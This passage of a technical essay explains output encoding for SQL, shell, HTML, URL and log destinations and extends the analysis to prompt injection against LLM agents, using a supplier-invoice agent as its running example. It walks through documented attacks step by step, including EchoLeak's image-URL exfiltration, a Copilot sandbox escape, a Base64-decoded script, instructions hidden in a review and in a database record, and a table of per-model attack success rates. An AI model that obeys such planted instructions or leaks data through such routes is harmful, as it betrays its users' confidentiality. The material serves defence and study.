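SELECT status FROM orders WHERE supplier = '[name]' AND year = [year]
```

Before the database runs a query, it parses it into a tree, with the whole statement at the top, the conditions below it, and single text literals and numbers at the ends of the branches. An ordinary name or year occupies one of these end nodes. If someone enters the year as a number followed by `OR` and a condition that is always true, the database parses the input as a number, an operator and another condition, and no single node covers exactly the supplied text. Because the added condition is always true, the query returns every supplier's orders.

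Su and Wassermann call a query an attack if it meets two conditions:

1. The query has a valid parse tree, so the database would run it.
2. At least one outside value in the query is not the complete text under a single node of a permitted type.

The developer chooses the permitted types. Many programs need only literals, but the bug tracker Bugzilla lets users save search conditions, so it must also permit whole conditions. In plain terms, a value is an injection when it changes the structure of the command that contains it. This definition does not rely on a list of dangerous words. An instruction to delete a table, for example, is harmless inside a text literal, where the database only compares it with suppliers' names.

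Su and Wassermann turned the definition into a checker, SQLCHECK. It puts markers around each outside value, keeps them there while the program assembles the query, and then parses the result with a grammar that allows markers only around a single permitted unit. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language it blocked all 18,424 attack queries and allowed all 3,824 legitimate ones, taking about 3 milliseconds per query. They also proved that the method allows exactly the queries that are grammatical and not attacks. The proof matters more than the test, which mainly confirms that the code matches the proof and included no attacks designed to defeat SQLCHECK.

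The definition leaves out one kind of failure. If the program puts D'Arcy's name into the template, the apostrophe closes the text literal after the "D", the rest is not valid SQL, and the query fails. This is no attack, because the first condition does not hold, but the agent still can't find the order. Output encoding has to deal with both problems. It rewrites a value *v* as *e*(*v*) for one position in one interpreter's input, so that for every possible *v*:

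- the command keeps the structure the developer intended;
- the interpreter recovers exactly *v* as the data at that position.

Deleting the apostrophe meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the database would then look for "DArcy". MITRE's *CWE-116*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, also defines missing encoding by its effect on structure. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links OWASP's category of improper output handling to CWE-116, so the weakness in agents is a known one with a newer name.

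### Encoding, validation, sanitisation and parameterised calls

Developers use "validation", "sanitization" and "encoding" loosely, and MITRE lists "output validation" and "output sanitization" as alternative names for output encoding. The three can treat the apostrophe in D'Arcy's name differently.

| Treatment | What the software does | Result for `D'Arcy & Fils <Lyon>` |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Accepts or rejects the value | The name passes, or the company can't register the supplier |
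| Sanitisation | Removes forbidden parts and keeps the rest | `<Lyon>` disappears |
| Output encoding | Rewrites the value for one interpreter | The stored text looks different, but the reader sees the full name |
| Parameterised call | Sends the value separately from the command | The name stays as it is |

Validation works well for values with a narrow format. A year restricted to digits, for example, can't change the query. But validation works badly for names such as O'Reilly, MITRE's example, which any sensible check would accept even though the apostrophe breaks a query.

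Sanitisation is for text that should keep some of its formatting, such as a dashboard note with bold type and bullet points. Encoding would display the formatting codes instead of applying them. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends the DOMPurify library for sanitisation, but warns that changing the text after cleaning it can undo the protection and that people regularly discover ways around such libraries. Encoding is safer for a plain note about an invoice because it doesn't depend on an up-to-date list of dangerous tags.

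Parameterised calls take priority over all of these where they exist. Requirement 5.3.5 of OWASP's verification standard, *Context-specific output encoding is used*, reserves encoding for places that have no parameterised or safer mechanism.

### One supplier name in six places

The right treatment depends on which program reads the name next.

| Destination | Without treatment | Right treatment | What the code writes or passes |
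|---|---|---|---|
| HTML page | The browser hides `<Lyon>` | HTML encoding | `D&#x27;Arcy &amp; Fils &lt;Lyon&gt;` |
| URL parameter | The `&` starts a new parameter, so the server receives only `D'Arcy` | Percent-encoding | `D%27Arcy%20%26%20Fils%20%3CLyon%3E` |
| Database query | The apostrophe ends the literal and the query fails | Parameterised query | The original name, as a separate value |
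| Shell argument | The apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes, and the command fails | List of arguments, without a shell | The original name, as one item in the list |
| Spreadsheet cell | Nothing, but a name beginning with `=` becomes a formula | Cell marked as text | The original name |
| Log line | Nothing, but a name with a line break creates a false entry | Structured log field | The original name, with any line break written as `\n` |

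**HTML pages.** One page can contain several interpreters. HTML encoding works for text between tags, and nearly the same encoding works inside a quoted attribute, such as the title of a link. It fails in an attribute that holds JavaScript, because the browser decodes the HTML before it runs the script. If the dashboard's own script adds the note to the page, the developer can avoid encoding by assigning the original name to the `textContent` property. The browser then creates plain text without parsing any HTML, so this is the browser's equivalent of a parameterised call. If the developer encodes the name first, any ampersand in it will appear on the screen as `&amp;`.

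**URLs.** A link to the supplier's record needs percent-encoding for the name in the address, then HTML attribute encoding for the whole address in the page. The second step is easy to skip because the address already looks safe, but `encodeURIComponent`, JavaScript's standard function for the first step, leaves apostrophes unchanged. In an attribute with single quotes, the link would end after the "D". A complete address from a supplier also needs a check on how it begins, because a browser may run certain addresses as scripts even if the page encodes them correctly. OWASP advises accepting only addresses that begin with `http` or `https`. An address that passes this check can still send company data to a stranger, and encoding doesn't prevent that.

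**Database queries.** In a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the name separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT status FROM orders WHERE supplier = ? AND year = ?",
           (name, year))
```

The alternative is escaping, a form of encoding that marks special characters so that the database reads them as text. In SQL, this usually means doubling the apostrophe, as in `D''Arcy`. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* labels escaping "strongly discouraged", and Su and Wassermann's main example, an online shop, shows why. The shop's code doubles every apostrophe, but the attacker writes into a numeric field without quotation marks around it, so the attack needs no apostrophe. Escaping works only if the developer matches it correctly to every position in every query, whereas the structure of a parameterised query is fixed before the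 name arrives.

Placeholders can't stand for table names, column names or sort direction. If the agent may sort invoices by date or amount, the code should take the column name from a fixed list and use the model's text only to select which one.

**Shell arguments.** Suppose a tool prints payment slips through a command-line program. If the tool builds one string and passes it to a shell, apostrophes, ampersands and angle brackets all have special meanings. In a name without the apostrophe, the ampersand would end one command and start another. MITRE's *CWE-88* recommends passing a list of separate arguments instead, which works like a parameterised query:

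```python
subprocess.run(["print-slip", "--", name])
```

No shell parses the name here, but `print-slip` does, and many programs treat an argument that begins with a dash as an option. The `--` marks the end of the options in programs that support it. For programs that don't, the code can require the name to begin with a letter or digit. Passing arguments separately protects only against injection into the shell, and the program that receives them may also be an interpreter.

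**Spreadsheet cells.** A CSV file has no way to mark a cell as text. Quotation marks around a field keep its commas in place, but spreadsheet programs may still run a field that begins with an equals sign as a formula. The code can avoid this by writing a proper spreadsheet file and setting the cell's type to text. The usual workaround in a CSV file is to put an apostrophe before the equals sign, but every other program that reads the file then gets an altered name. The workaround therefore fails the second requirement of encoding and is a poor choice for a file that the bank or the accounting system will import.

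**Log lines.** In a plain-text log, each line is one event, so a supplier name containing a line break can add a line that looks like a genuine approval, and an auditor may later believe it. Writing each event as JSON, with the name in its own field, prevents this because the JSON serializer writes the line break as `\n`. Angle brackets in the name are harmless in the file, but a browser-based log viewer must encode the name for HTML.

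### Encoding at the point of use

Software should encode a value just before passing it to the interpreter. In the log viewer example, the code may write the log before anyone has decided to view it in a browser. *C4*, OWASP's guidance on encoding and escaping, gives the same advice because encoding too early interferes with other uses of the text.

Suppose the company HTML-encodes suppliers' names as soon as they arrive. The database contains `D&#x27;Arcy &amp; Fils &lt;Lyon&gt;`, so a search for the real name finds nothing, and the bank may receive a payment to a payee it doesn't recognise. The dashboard correctly encodes everything it displays, so it encodes the name again, turning each `&` into `&amp;`. The finance team then sees the codes instead of the original characters. OWASP calls this double encoding and expects it to weaken security indirectly. If enough names look wrong, people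 demand exceptions or turn the encoding off.

The wrong encoding can also make an attack possible. MITRE describes a program that HTML-encodes a username and then puts it into a shell command. Encoding turns an apostrophe in the username into a sequence that ends in a semicolon. The shell treats that semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another, so the attacker doesn't have to type one.

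A company can enforce permissions centrally, at a gateway between the harness and the tools, but it has to encode values at each destination. OWASP's objection to similar filters in web applications applies here too, because a filter that processes every request can't determine whether a value will end up in HTML, in a script or somewhere else. When `update_supplier` saves a name, the gateway has no information about the pages, exports and commands that will later use it.

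The model should not do the encoding either. It may skip this step or encode text that the dashboard will encode again, and an attacker who can steer the model can also interfere with the encoding. OWASP's *Encode and Escape Data* recommends encoding on a trusted system with a standard, tested routine. For the dashboard, this means a few lines of ordinary code in `post_note` or, better, in the template that displays the notes.

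One advantage of agents is that a tool call reaches the harness as JSON, with the supplier's name in its own field, so the value starts out separate from any command. The tool's code loses that separation if it pastes the field into a longer string. If the tool takes a complete command or a piece of HTML as its argument, the model has already mixed the value into it before any code runs.

### The supplier writes part of the agent's text

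This matters more because the agent's output can include text written by people outside the company. When the agent posts on a dashboard that D'Arcy & Fils will deliver on Monday, the name comes from the supplier, and perhaps most of the sentence does too. Even an accurate summary includes the supplier's name, so the supplier can get text onto the dashboard without tricking the model. With a prompt injection, the supplier may also be able to control the rest of the message. OWASP therefore advises developers to treat the model "as any other user" and to handle its output accordingly.

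The software has to treat the model's whole output as untrusted and encode all of it, including the sentences the model wrote itself, because it can't reliably identify the parts that came from the supplier. SQLCHECK's markers survive when ordinary code joins strings, but a model may rewrite, translate or summarise the text, and a marker may then no longer surround the right words.

The same applies to text the agent reads back from the company's own database. OWASP describes a customer who plants a script in the address field of an account and then phones customer service about a bill. When a staff member opens the bill, the script runs with the staff member's access. With an agent, the delay can be longer, as when the agent saves a supplier's name in March and a clerk opens the record in another program in June.

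Output encoding is needed even when a model is trained not to write harmful markup. Recent models do refuse many requests for such markup, but D'Arcy's name gives them no reason to refuse, and it still disappears from a page, breaks a query or stops a command when it isn't encoded. Models also can't judge harm from the text alone, because harm depends on the destination. A support agent that explains a scripting flaw to a developer should quote the script. The script does nothing in a plain-text email but runs in a page that doesn't encode it, and the model may not know where its answer will appear.

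Attackers can also disguise the text. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated in DeepSeek's chat service in 2024. The prompt contained a script in Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits, and asked the model to decode it and return only the result. The model did so, and the chat page ran the decoded script, which could read the user's login token. HTML encoding in the page would have displayed the script as text, whether or not the model recognized the attack.

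Encoding is also justified even at a model failure rate of one in a million, because correct encoding leaves the displayed text unchanged. Permission limits, by contrast, can block legitimate payments.

### Old flaws behind new models

An August 2026 study by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examines eight classic web flaws that an attacker can exploit through a model. Five have documented cases, including the injection of code into database queries, web pages and shell commands. The other three are scenarios the researchers constructed, and they measured only one of them, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that outsiders can't reach.

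Their test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches any address the model supplies. An administration service on the same machine accepts requests only from that machine, so an outsider can't contact it, but the tool can. The researchers tried four kinds of direct attack, asking the model in the chat to probe a port, read users' records, delete something, or do so at an address that returns no response. In an indirect attack, they hid the instruction in a concert review and then asked an innocent question about the concert. They ran each attack ten times on each model.

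| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded, of 40 | Hidden in a review, of 10 | Hidden in a review, with stricter instructions, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter instructions, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others, stopped every direct attack. They also protected GPT-oss against the hidden instruction, which contained the false claim that the list now included the administration service, but they made Llama's results against it worse. Two models resisted every attack, so the objection about well-trained models holds for some models and some attacks. But the ten attempts were made in a single conversation, where earlier refusals can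 influence later ones, and the researchers did not refine their prompts to defeat the models that refused.

The experiment measures how readily models pass an attacker's text to a tool, not how well encoding works. Encoding would not have helped TicketOracle as built, because its tool accepts a complete address. The remedy is to make the tool accept only an event's identifier, which ordinary code validates and inserts into a fixed address. The model could then ask about the wrong concert but could not reach the administration service. This would hold for both Llama and Claude.

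Template engines, which fill in web pages and emails, can similarly receive a model's answer either as the template itself or as a value to insert into one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application, first documented by Fengyu Liu and colleagues in 2025, that used the model's answer as the template, so instructions in the answer could run commands on the server. If the developers had written a fixed template and passed the answer in as a value, the engine would have inserted the instructions as text.

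In 2025, Rodrigo Pedro and colleagues studied chatbots in which LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, asked a model to write a database query and then ran it. The database account could read every table and run any statement, so a visitor could get the full list of users by asking for it. A prompt injection could also override instructions not to delete data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had no success with similar techniques on the newer models in their study. Parameterised queries would have done little to protect the chatbots in Pedro's study, because the model was supposed to write the whole command, but a database account with fewer permissions would have reduced the damage.

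In 2024, Tong Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith, a tool that traces paths from a user's input, through a model, to functions that run code. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 11 of these received CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for security flaws. A CVE identifier confirms that a product had a flaw, but not that every company using the product has installed a fix.

At least one MCP server, `aws-mcp-server`, had the same weakness. It offered a tool for running Amazon's cloud commands, and the security company Snyk found that it would also run a second command appended to the permitted one (CVE-2025-5277). An outsider usually can't contact such a server, because it runs on a developer's own machine, but an attacker can hide an instruction in a file that the developer's coding assistant will read. When the developer later asks for a list of storage folders, the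 model adds the attacker's command to the call. If the server had split the request into separate arguments and run it without a shell, the added command would have reached Amazon's program only as extra arguments. One case is little evidence of how common the flaw is among the many thousands of MCP servers in use, but others probably have it, because accepting a command as a single string is a natural first design.

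### When a model writes the tool

Models increasingly write the tools' code as well as the calls to them. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) compared 411 code samples from nine open-weight models with 117 Stack Overflow answers. The samples covered 31 tasks with security risks, and automated text-pattern matching identified the safe and unsafe practices in each sample.

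When the task was to display a user's text in a web page, all 12 model samples used a template that encodes the text automatically, and none of the 4 human samples did. When the task was to run a shell command with a user's input, 5 of 12 model samples used the unsafe form, compared with 1 of 7 human samples.

The web page result is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few samples, but popular Stack Overflow answers are often old, and short fragments may leave the encoding to code elsewhere. The shell result is much weaker, because a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about one time in four even if models and people made the error equally often. Text patterns can also miss safe code written unusually, and the study didn't include the strongest commercial models.

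Rashidi's explanation is still plausible. The models do well when the safe method is also the popular one, as with templates and parameterised queries, and badly when they have to anticipate a danger that the request didn't mention. Passing one string to a shell is the shortest program that works. In a further test, the models were asked to repair the flawed samples and fixed 77% of them. In one recurring type of failure, they removed the unsafe line without adding the correct defence.

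A company can find many of these mistakes without reading the code by registering a test supplier named `D'Arcy & Fils <Lyon>`, having the agent process an invoice from it, and checking the name in every page, export, log and printed slip. If the name is shortened, garbled or missing anywhere, some code is applying the wrong encoding or none. This test would miss the flaw in Su and Wassermann's numeric field, which never receives a supplier's name, so every field that accepts outside text needs its own awkward test value.

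## Where output encoding does not help

Output encoding protects the structure of a command that a developer wrote and an agent fills in. When the agent writes the whole command, there is no fixed structure to protect. Encoding also can't help when the next program reads the text as intended and the result is still harmful, as with a link that contains confidential data or a payment to the wrong supplier. No encoding routine exists for text that another language model will read.

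### Queries that the model writes

Suppose an analyst asks which suppliers have raised their prices most since January. No developer foresaw the question, so the agent writes the SQL itself and passes it to `run_query`, the tool that accepts any database command. Escaping the query would turn it into text that the database could store but not run. A placeholder wouldn't help either, because there is no surrounding command to insert the query into. The company can still control which queries the database accepts and what data they can reach.

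One method is to parse the query and compare the whole tree with a list of permitted constructions. The list might allow a single `SELECT` statement on named tables, with a few harmless functions. Looking only at the outermost statement is not enough. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, this is one valid query:

```sql
WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING *)
SELECT count(*) FROM gone
```

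The outer statement only counts rows, but the inner one deletes every order. A checker that examines every node of the parse tree would reject this query. But the checker may still interpret a query differently from how the database does. MySQL, for example, runs the contents of certain comments, which a parser written for another database would skip. The checker can prevent this particular mismatch by generating a new query from its own tree and sending that instead, which leaves out anything it skipped.

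Parsing also doesn't show how much work a query will take. If the orders table has a million rows, a query that joins it to itself without a condition produces a trillion combinations, and every node in its parse tree may be on the permitted list. The database therefore also needs a time limit on queries.

A read-only database account is a stronger control on changes and would block the deletion above. But in PostgreSQL, a `SELECT` can call a function that runs with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's, and every account can call a new function by default. A read-only account can therefore change data through such a function, even one written for another purpose, unless an administrator has withdrawn permission to call it.

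A read-only role can also still read too much. A restricted view, a saved query that other queries can use like a table, limits what the agent can see:

```sql
CREATE VIEW supplier_prices AS
SELECT supplier, order_date, item, unit_price
FROM orders
```

If the agent's account can read this view but not the tables behind it, no query can return bank details. Views are less effective when the company wants to release totals but keep individual figures secret. If total payments to all suppliers are 310,000 euros and the total without S-118 is 305,800, then S-118 received 4,200. Each query returns only a permitted total, so to prevent this the company has to check combinations of queries.

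The company can also isolate execution by running queries on a copy of the database that has no network access. A bad query then damages or slows only the copy. The answers may be slightly out of date, and isolation doesn't keep confidential data out of the results returned to the agent. Tasks that have to change live records can't run on a copy, so they still need a narrow tool such as `update_supplier`.

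When the model writes general programs, security depends more on isolation, because allowing only harmless constructions would rule out most of a language like Python. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents, runs Python in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways for an attacker's email to get confidential data out of Copilot, one of which used this sandbox. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers got around the sandbox's restrictions and had the code send data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on 17 September.

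For the analyst's agent, the read-only role and the views should be the main controls. Parsing is a useful addition, but a company that relies on it alone must anticipate everything the query language allows.

### Addresses that carry data out

A web address can carry data as well as a destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. If an agent's answer contains an image whose address ends in a supplier's account number, the browser sends that number to the image's server when it tries to display the picture, even if the picture doesn't exist. Percent-encoding the address doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the account number.

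EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, worked this way. The attack, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct in *EchoLeak*, had four main steps.

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents.
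3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes an image. The image's address contains confidential details from the documents.
4. The employee's browser requests the image, which delivers the details to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had defences at several of these points, and the attack got past each of them. A classifier looked for injected instructions but missed these, because they read like a message to a person. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but recognised only one of the two common ways to write them. The last defence was a content security policy, a list that a website sends to the browser with each page. It states which sites the page may load images, scripts and other material from, and the browser refuses everything else. A dashboard that needs no outside images could send this one:

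```text
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self'
```

Here `'self'` means the dashboard's own site. Copilot's policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed several Microsoft services. One of them, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch any address given in a request. The browser therefore contacted a permitted Microsoft address, and Microsoft's server passed the data on to the attacker.

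Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Nobody is known to have used it against a customer. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Researchers stole the data through EchoLeak in a demonstration, and an earlier Copilot flaw had already allowed something similar, so Reddy and Gujral overstate its importance when they call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), researchers found in February 2024 that an email could get Copilot to put inbox data into a link. The user had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak made the request automatically.

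### When the allowed site is the leak

An allow-list of sites assumes that data sent to a permitted site stays there. Several later cases show how often this is false.

| Case | Site on the list | Why the list did not stop the leak |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft Teams | The service fetched other addresses on request |
| SearchLeak | Bing | Bing's server could be made to send a request elsewhere |
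| ReLeak, image route | Bing | Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server |
| Antigravity | webhook.site | Anyone can open an account there and read incoming requests |

SearchLeak affected Copilot's enterprise search. The security company Varonis combined the Bing problem with a prompt injection and a timing flaw in the software that cleans Copilot's HTML (The Next Web, *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*). Willison, a developer who writes about the security of language models, noted that the browser in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had a default list of allowed sites that included one built to record requests. That mistake is easy to correct, but the Bing problem is much harder because a search engine has good reasons to fetch pages from everywhere.

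Redirects cause a similar problem. A reputable site may forward visitors to an address contained in the link, so a request to a permitted site can end at a different one. AINews' *How OpenAI prevents URL-based data exfiltration in ChatGPT AI agents* gives this as OpenAI's reason for not relying on a list of well-known sites.

A content security policy also controls only what a page loads in a browser. It doesn't normally stop a user from clicking a link, and it has no effect on requests that come from a server. In another ReLeak route, Copilot saved an office document containing a link with confidential data in its address, and Microsoft's background software later requested that address. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used a hidden instruction in an email to make the agent visit an address that contained inbox data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that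 the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have seen it.

The simplest remedy is not to display outside links or images. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon closed a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer rendering links, and the security company Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that Gemini does not render external images. Checkmarx also reports that Microsoft would not commit to fixing an image leak in its Copilot Chat because it did not consider the leak a vulnerability. That position is hard to reconcile with the score Microsoft gave EchoLeak. The finance team does not need outside links or images in the invoice dashboard, so `post_note` should produce plain text, and ordinary code can use the supplier number to add a link to the supplier's record.

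An agent that does research on the web needs to open URLs, so OpenAI checks which ones ChatGPT opens instead of blocking them all. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI's crawler keeps a list of URLs it has found on the public web, and ChatGPT may open those freely. A URL that the model has just composed, perhaps with an account number in it, won't be on the list. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

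This is a better rule than a list of trusted sites because it examines the exact address. It can still leak a small amount of data, since the choice among public addresses can convey information. If an attacker has published *N* pages that the crawler has recorded, a visit to one of them reveals up to log₂ *N* bits. With 200 pages, one for each digit at each position, an attacker could learn a 20-digit account number in 20 visits. This is slower and more conspicuous than EchoLeak's single request, and limiting the number of visits would reduce the leak further. Embrace The Red concludes that attacks have become more complex but the problem isn't solved.

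Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences. ReLeak shows the weakness of blocking only known methods. Between EchoLeak and ReLeak, Copilot gained new ways to produce files and run code, and each created another way to exfiltrate data. It is safer to block all outgoing requests by default and permit only the few that the task needs.

### Correct in form and wrong in fact

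Many developers make a model's output more reliable by requiring structured output, text that must match a schema. For a payment, part of the schema might be:

```json
{"supplier": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^S-[0-9]{3}$"},
 "iban":     {"type": "string", "pattern": "^DE[0-9]{20}$"},
 "amount":   {"type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 5000}}
```

The harness can check the finished output against the schema and ask the model to try again if it doesn't match. A stricter method, constrained decoding, acts while the model writes. A model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The software removes the tokens that would break the schema and chooses from the rest. If the schema requires a number after `"amount":`, the model can't write "about four thousand" there.

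The model can still write the wrong number. An amount of 2,400 euros instead of 4,200 matches the schema, as does a payment to S-181 instead of S-118. A strict schema can even hide missing data. If `iban` is a required field and the invoice contains no account number, the model has to enter something that looks like one. The developer should therefore give the model a permitted way to report that a value is missing.

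Account numbers can be tested more strictly than by matching a pattern. To check an IBAN, the international format for bank accounts, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on), and checks that dividing the result by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. This catches any single mistyped digit, which is useful if a model miscopies a number. But the attacker's IBAN also passes, because it belongs to a real account.

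Research on model-written queries gives some idea of how often a valid query returns the wrong answer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reviews systems that turn questions into SQL. On BIRD, a benchmark with 12,751 questions about 95 real databases, the best published system in the survey returned the right result for 81.67% of the test questions. Newer models have probably improved on this, but many of the errors come from ambiguity in the question. "Name" may match a column in two different tables, and "last year" may mean the calendar year or the past twelve months. If an analyst asks what the company paid S-118 last year, either reading gives a believable total from a valid query that every control on `run_query` permits.

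When Singh and colleagues matched OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications with MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, misinformation was the only risk without a counterpart. Their explanation is that misinformation comes from how models generate text rather than from a flaw in the code. That seems right, but accountants have long dealt with false documents, mainly by comparing a claim with a record that the claimant doesn't control.

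For the invoice agent, the schema should contain only the invoice number, and ordinary code should look up the rest, as a token issuer should. The model can still select the wrong invoice, so the code should also confirm that the invoice is unpaid and that the goods arrived. The database may also be wrong if someone has already changed the account number because of a false email. A clerk can guard against that by phoning the supplier before any change of account, using a number from an old contract rather than from the email.

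### When the next reader is a language model

Text that an agent writes often goes to another model. A note on the dashboard or a supplier's name in the database may later enter another agent's input. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a test in which researchers added a record to a database of job advertisements. The record told the model to ignore its instructions and answer that there were no job postings. When a user later asked a chatbot about vacancies, the chatbot could say there were none. Neither a parameterised query nor a read-only role would have prevented this, because the query would have stored the record correctly and the role would have let the chatbot read it.

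The best-known argument that prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query is David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published it in December 2025. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. A database handles instructions and data differently. A parameterised query uses that difference, so no value can become an instruction, whatever it contains.
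2. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. Nothing in that process treats the two differently.
3. Marking some of the text as data, or training the model to respect the marks, therefore adds a distinction that the technology doesn't itself enforce.
4. Such methods can make attacks less likely, but they may never exclude them in the way that parameterised queries exclude SQL injection.

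Using their definition of database injection, Su and Wassermann could prove their checker correct because SQL has a grammar that determines exactly where a value begins and ends in the parse tree. A prompt has no such grammar, and the model doesn't compute a fixed structure from it, so nobody can prove that the model will treat a rewritten email only as a value.

David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but a developer who uses a model has to assume some confusion will remain and so limit the harm it can cause. He adds that a task may not suit a language model if the company can't accept the remaining risk. Christodorescu and colleagues draw a comparison with processors, which can mark an area of memory so that nothing in it runs as a program. If that mark worked only 99% of the time, attackers would search for the 1% of cases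 where it failed, and they can search for text that fools a model in the same way.

Premise 2 is true of how current models take in text, but it doesn't prove that a model can't learn to reliably tell instructions from quotations. People read both with the same eyes, yet a clerk who reads "pay this today" in a stranger's letter doesn't take it as an order from the boss. Experiments are needed to find out how close models can get to that.

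### Attempts to build the missing boundary

The easiest approach is to put outside text between delimiters, such as a pair of tags, and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside them. Reddy and Gujral say that a strict version of this could have blocked EchoLeak. An attacker could try to end the block early by writing a closing tag in the email, but the harness can prevent this by escaping that tag or using a random one for each message. This step is output encoding, and it keeps the tags in the right places, but the defense still depends on the model ignoring instructions between them.

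Microsoft's version, spotlighting, goes further and can insert a special character between all the words of the outside text, so that every part is marked. In the original experiments, published in 2024, Hines and colleagues found that it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but those attacks did not adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each of twelve defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported rates for most of them were near zero. The 2026 AutoDojo tests showed the same pattern with filters. ReLeak provides evidence from a product in daily use. Faisal reports that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three routes.

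Labels can still help. In the SudoBench tests, models refused far more unauthorised requests when they had the source of each text and the user's permissions, but they allowed some.

Developers can also train the model to distinguish instructions from data. They put instructions inside marked data and reward the model for ignoring them and completing the user's task. The strongest recent models are clearly better at this than those of 2024. Fable 5 resisted the attacks in Kodathala's small tests, but every model in the Gray Swan contest failed against some attacks. These results support David C's narrower claim that training lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

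The most promising designs don't ask the model to keep instructions and data apart. They keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model sees the user's request and writes a short program before anything from outside arrives. For the invoice agent it might be:

```python
email = read_email(invoice="INV-2071")
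bill  = extract(email, ["order_number", "total"])
order = find_order(bill.order_number)
if bill.total == order.amount:
    pay_invoice(order.supplier, order.amount)
```

The `extract` step uses a second model, which reads the email but has no tools and can return only the two fields. Ordinary code runs the program, records where each value came from, and can refuse a call, for example if a payee's account came from an email. An instruction in the email to change the supplier's bank details has no effect, because the program contains no call to `update_supplier` and nothing in the email can add one. This is very close to a parameterised query, where the command is fixed before the data arrives and the data can only supply values.

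In the published tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with this guarantee, against 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for an agent that moves money. Alhindi's result supports the same conclusion, since the changes to the supplier's account stopped once an ordinary program replaced the agent that read the mail.

This is consistent with the NCSC argument, because the boundary is in the code around the models, not inside either model. The `extract` model is still as confusable as before. A hostile email can make it return a false total or another order's number, and the program will use that value, so the checks against independent records are still necessary. Christodorescu and colleagues also note that these designs need tools with a clear meaning, which agents that click on a screen don't have.

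The design also fails when the text has to determine the plan. Paying an invoice takes the same steps every time, but an agent that answers complaints has to read each complaint before it can choose its steps. David C cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. A customer may ask for a refund but can't approve one, so after reading the complaint the agent could draft a refund and leave the approval to an employee. This rule makes the agent less useful, because most of its value lies in settling complaints without an employee.

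## Using the three controls together

The table applies the three controls to eight faults that could affect the invoice agent. Each control is assumed to work as designed, which means that the bank honours idempotency keys and checks every request against a detailed token, and that each program encodes text for the place where it appears.

| Fault | Minimal permissions | Idempotency | Output encoding |
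|---|---|---|---|
| An email tells the agent to pay a stranger's account | Stops it, because the token names the account on file | Misses | Misses |
| A payment request times out after the bank has paid | Misses | Stops the second payment | Misses |
| The network delivers a payment request twice | Misses | Stops the second payment | Misses |
| A supplier's name contains a script | Misses | Misses | Stops it |
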